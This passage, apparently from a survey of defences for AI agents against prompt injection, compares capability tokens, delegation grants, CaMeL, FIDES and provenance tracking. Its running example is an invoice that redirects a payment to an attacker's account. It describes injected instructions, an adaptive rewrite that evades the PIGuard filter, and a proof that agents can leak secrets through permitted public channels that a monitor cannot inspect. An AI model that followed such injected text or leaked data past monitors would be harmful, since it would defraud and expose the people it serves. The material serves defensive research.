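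An agent can pass a narrower token to another agent in the same session. If $a$ is the action, $r$ the resource, $b$ the number of calls, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ how many more times an agent may pass the authority on, the new token must satisfy

$$a'=a,\quad r'=r,\quad b'\le b,\quad e'\le e,\quad d'<d.$$

The token in the example banking policy doesn't specify the recipient, so AgentCap checks where the recipient value came from before it issues the token. The company would mark the owner's request and its saved supplier records as trusted, and the text of invoices as untrusted. `M-9` appears only in the invoice, so AgentCap refuses the request. `N-1` also appears in the supplier records, so the assistant can pay it. AgentCap is partly a provenance system, and a token alone wouldn't have stopped the fraud.

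The banking policy doesn't protect the amount in this way, so £48,000 to `N-1` would go through. If the company protected the amount too, the assistant could pay only when the figure also appeared in a trusted record, such as the original order.

The trust score could let an attacker who can't steal money stop the company from paying its bills. The score starts at 0.8 by default, each refused request reduces it by 30%, and the example policy requires at least 0.8 for transfers. With these settings, one refused payment to `M-9` would lower the score to 0.56 and block the next genuine payment. The agent would then need 79 normal actions to recover. A lower threshold for payments would reduce this problem but give a compromised agent more attempts.

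On AgentDojo, AgentCap produced these results:

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with AgentCap | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 45.63% | 5.09% | 33.23% | 0% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 73.61% | 74.88% | 75.68% | 75.04% |

In tests without attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate from 23.24% to 8.63% for GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero for GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run.

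Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found three reasons why some attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o. Some attackers only wanted the model to write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. In other cases, the policy didn't protect the argument that the attacker changed, or the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, but none of the benchmark's attacks got through them, which is partly due to the model.

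Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's tools and user tasks, and didn't change them after seeing the results. That is a fair way to run the test, but a company would have to write its policies without a full list of what its staff will ask for.

### Passing authority to another agent

*DelegateGuard* covers agents that delegate parts of a task to other agents. In its main example, an assistant summarises a confidential contract and asks a second agent to format the result. One clause in the contract is an instruction for the formatter to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address.

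DelegateGuard gives each agent a capability based on a grant

$$G=\langle h,p,L,O,S,d,r\rangle.$$

Here $h$ is the agent that holds the grant, $p$ is the purpose, and $L$ is the set of data labels the grant covers, such as "confidential contract". $O$ is the set of permitted operations, $S$ the set of permitted destinations, $d$ how much further the agent may delegate, and $r$ whether someone has revoked the grant. An agent can pass on any part of its grant but can't add to it. The formatter's grant includes only one destination, the reply to the user, so DelegateGuard blocks it from sending anything to the outside address.

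Revoking a grant also cancels every grant made from it. Otherwise, when an agent queues work, a worker might start it after the user has cancelled the whole task.

The assistant could delegate reading the invoice to an agent whose only destination is the assistant, so text in the invoice couldn't get that agent to pay anyone. But the assistant still has to make the payment, and DelegateGuard checks the destination but not ordinary arguments. If the company defines the destination as "the bank", DelegateGuard treats `M-9` and `N-1` the same. To distinguish them, the company would have to define a separate destination for each supplier.

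Two small open models, run as workers, attempted the attacker's action, one in 42 of 45 cases and the other in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt, as any working implementation would, because each attack needed authority outside the grant or came after the grant was revoked. The comparison with a plain list of allowed destinations is more informative, because DelegateGuard stopped ten actions that the list allowed. Five came from workers whose task had been cancelled, and the other five would have sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

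The grant itself has to be right. When the researchers added one outside address to it "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

### Why a permitted channel can still leak

In a longer test, agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. All nine leaks came from code review tasks, where the agent's job included posting a public comment.

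DelegateGuard's Proposition 1 shows that if a monitor ignores a message's content and length, an agent can leak a secret through any permitted action that sends data to a destination outsiders can see. This holds even if the monitor checks who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the labels, the destination and the chain of delegation.

The proof is short. Write the monitor's decision as

$$f(h,p,o,L,s,c),$$

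where $o$ is the operation, $s$ the destination and $c$ the chain of delegation. The message isn't one of the inputs. Suppose the monitor allows a harmless comment. An agent that replaces the comment with a secret, and leaves everything else the same, gets the same answer from $f$. The monitor allows the secret, and anyone who can see the destination can read it.

The proof gives both messages the same labels. The monitor could refuse the secret if it had an accurate label that the harmless comment lacked. But in the tests of attacks that stayed within an agent's authority, DelegateGuard relied on labels declared by the worker, so a compromised worker could leave one out. Even accurate labels might not help if the reviewer has to read a secret vulnerability report to write a useful comment, because a proper comment and a leak might both carry the report's label.

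The invoice assistant has the same problem with payment references, which Northgate can read. *DelegateGuard* recommends adding a content check for such channels. Its own simple version blocked every message that contained the secret. This stopped all the leaks, but the agents completed only 20% of their tasks because the check also blocked confidential material from reaching the people who had asked for it. The company can solve the problem more easily by having ordinary software copy the invoice number into the reference.

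### From a request to a plan

CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, stops outside text from affecting which steps an agent takes. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow (the sequence of steps) from data flow (the values that pass between them). Ma, Li and colleagues explain in *AutoDojo* (2026) that CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material but can't call any tools.

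For the owner's request to pay Northgate's latest invoice, the privileged model might write:

```
invoice = latest_invoice("Northgate")
amount  = extract("total due", invoice)
account = extract("account to pay", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

The software runs the program line by line. On the second and third lines, it gets a value from the quarantined model and records that the value came from the invoice. Before it runs `pay`, it checks the source of each argument against a policy for that tool.

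If the attacker adds an instruction to forward the company's contracts, the assistant won't send them, because the program has no step for that. But the fixed program doesn't protect the payment. Its third line reads the account from the invoice and correctly returns `M-9`. The policy has to block that payment by requiring the account to come from the owner or the saved suppliers. A better third line would look up Northgate's saved account, so the program would pay `N-1`. The amount would still come from the invoice, so the policy has to accept an untrusted amount or the assistant can't pay any bills.

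This design has trouble when the steps depend on what the agent reads. If the owner asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model can't write the full program without seeing the list.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a Microsoft system called FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the software combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the whole:

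$$\{A,B,C\}\cap\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}.$$

Two basic rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. The second rule would have kept the reorganisation plan out of Chloe's channel.

Applied simply, the first rule prevents the assistant from doing its job, because everything the model writes after reading the invoice counts as untrusted, including a request to pay `N-1`. FIDES therefore stores the invoice's text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.

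The answer normally goes into another variable. But if the question allows only yes or no, the operator can let the main model see the answer and act on it, as in the design for sorting bug reports. A wrong answer could still lead to a payment to Northgate that the company doesn't owe.

Even if the text is hidden from the model, the money can still go to the wrong account. The model could ask for the account number on the invoice, receive a variable containing `M-9`, and pass it to `pay` without seeing it. Costa and colleagues explain that a policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in a message. But the policies in their main tests didn't check arguments, so they apparently wouldn't have caught this version of the fraud.

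FIDES also stops only direct flows of information, so somebody who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to work out part of a secret. Rajani and colleagues' simple provenance tracking misses this implicit influence too. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would essentially mean blocking every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the checks reduced the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

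| Setting | No checks | Checks, with the text visible to the model | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded, while Costa and colleagues count none with the checks in place. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and decided they weren't real successes.

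The labels in this test favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password. The policy allowed this because amounts were labelled trusted, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

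The lost tasks have two main causes. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables, and a stronger model helped. OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. The other losses are intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

### When the attacker rewrites the bill

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a defence may do well by recognising their wording. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo, in which a model rewrites each attack up to six times, guided only by how often earlier versions succeeded. They tested ten defences with five models on AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack tasks.

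One of their examples closely resembles the invoice. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that the attacker has altered. PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences it classifies as injected instructions, deleted most of the original attack. The rewritten version contained no instructions to the agent and looked like a bill for a small verification fee, with a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard did not remove it, and the agent paid the attacker. Overall, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% once the attacker could adapt.

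CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences, keeping the success rate of the original attacks below 10%. But on four of the five models, it also made the agent fail more tasks than any other defence did. CaMeL's policies depend on where a value came from, so if the policies are right, rewording an attack doesn't help.

Another design, ROPE, blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content instead of the user. It reduced the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points, so its result is the most promising in the study for an operator who can't accept CaMeL's losses. The result isn't independent, though, because Ma and some colleagues from the study also designed ROPE.

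Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. With no defence, the original attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user gave every detail, 63.9% when the agent had to find a detail such as the recipient, and 87.5% when it had to find out what to do. Only four of the 57 tasks were in the last group, so the 87.5% figure is rough. The middle group included 11 of the 16 banking tasks, which, like the invoice, left a detail for the agent to find.

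For such tasks, tracking alone can't supply the missing decision. If the user wants to pay a new company and its account number appears only in the file, a genuine bill and an altered one have the same label, so a policy that refuses the altered bill also refuses the genuine one.

AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, includes more of these situations. *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as having longer tasks, plans that change along the way, and helpful instructions from third parties. According to Ma and colleagues, AgentDyn's developers reported that CaMeL completed none of the tasks and that no attack on it succeeded. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn themselves because that would have required writing extensive new policies for it.

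Researchers have continued to develop the approach. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and adapts AgentDojo to test them.

### How the designs compare

| | Per-call authorization | Capability tokens | Provenance tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | The tool and its argument values | Whether a valid token or grant covers this agent, action and resource | The sources of the call and its arguments |
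| Who writes the policy | The operator lists permitted values and limits | The operator writes rules for issuing tokens, or a trusted program turns the user's task into a grant | The operator labels data sources and writes rules for tools |
| Payment to `M-9` | Refused, because it isn't on the list | Refused if the token covers only `N-1`, or if the issuer checks the recipient's source | Refused if the rule covers the account number |
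| £48,000 to `N-1` | Refused if it is over the limit | Refused if the token limits the amount | Allowed, unless the amount must also come from a trusted source |
| Other attacks that remain | Harmful calls within the permitted values | Secrets sent through a permitted channel | Attacks through mislabelled data, and false statements to the user |
| Usefulness lost | New suppliers wait for the operator; barely measured | 3.1 to 7.2 percentage points on AgentDojo with AgentCap | From a few points with ROPE to more than half of the Slack and AgentDyn tasks with stricter systems |

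The figures in the last row come from different models and attacks, so they don't rank the designs.

A list of saved accounts is the simplest protection for the invoice, and the company needs that list for the other designs too. Lists work less well when a rule depends on what else the agent has read. *Data Flow Control* (2026) criticises defences that restrict tools or data without tracking the flow between them, because they also block safe actions. For example, an assistant that loses access to email whenever it opens a confidential file can't send a lunch invitation afterwards.

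Tracking provides this flexibility, but there is more policy to get right. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep information between requests, points out that detailed provenance rules can express things simple labels can't, but that the guarantee then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete.

### Why the model mustn't write its own limits

Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model's output must never become part of the policy that limits it, even indirectly, although a language model could draft a policy in seconds and operators would like the help. An invoice can change which account the model asks to pay, but ScopeGate compares that account with a list the invoice can't change. If the model could edit the list, the invoice's text could get it to add `M-9` first and then request the payment, which would pass the check.

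The same problem can arise by accident. Suppose the company lets its assistant update supplier records from incoming email. The assistant changes Northgate's record after an email about its "new account", and a later payment to `M-9` passes the checks in ScopeGate, AgentCap and CaMeL because each treats the record as trusted.

Some systems do use a model to write rules. Progent uses one to derive a policy from the user's request and update it while the agent works. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without attacks, against 78.35% for AgentCap, and more attacks succeeded against it. Its policies often allowed only the values that the model had predicted. The comparison favours AgentCap because its developers had read the benchmark's tasks before writing its policies. But Progent also did poorly in Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn,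 where it completed fewer than 7% of tasks. It resisted attacks well on AgentDojo, where their strongest attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini.

The risk of letting a model write the rules depends largely on what it has already read. CaMeL's privileged model writes the program before anyone opens the invoice, so the attacker can't influence the program, and people write the policies that check its tool calls. A model could similarly draft a policy from the owner's request alone for a person to review. Mellafe Zuvic's rule forbids even this. The rule is stricter than necessary for preventing prompt injection, but it also covers a model that somebody tampered with during training, which could write a bad policy without reading anything from an attacker.

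People write bad policies too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a program that looks for rules that conflict or allow dangerous combinations. In a customer-service policy, it found that nobody could get permission to delete a customer, because that permission required a second one that the policy didn't allow alongside it. A program can find such mistakes by comparing rules with each other, but it can't determine this way whether `M-9` belongs to Northgate. If Northgate really changes banks, someone at the company has to confirm the new account with Northgate and add it to the list.
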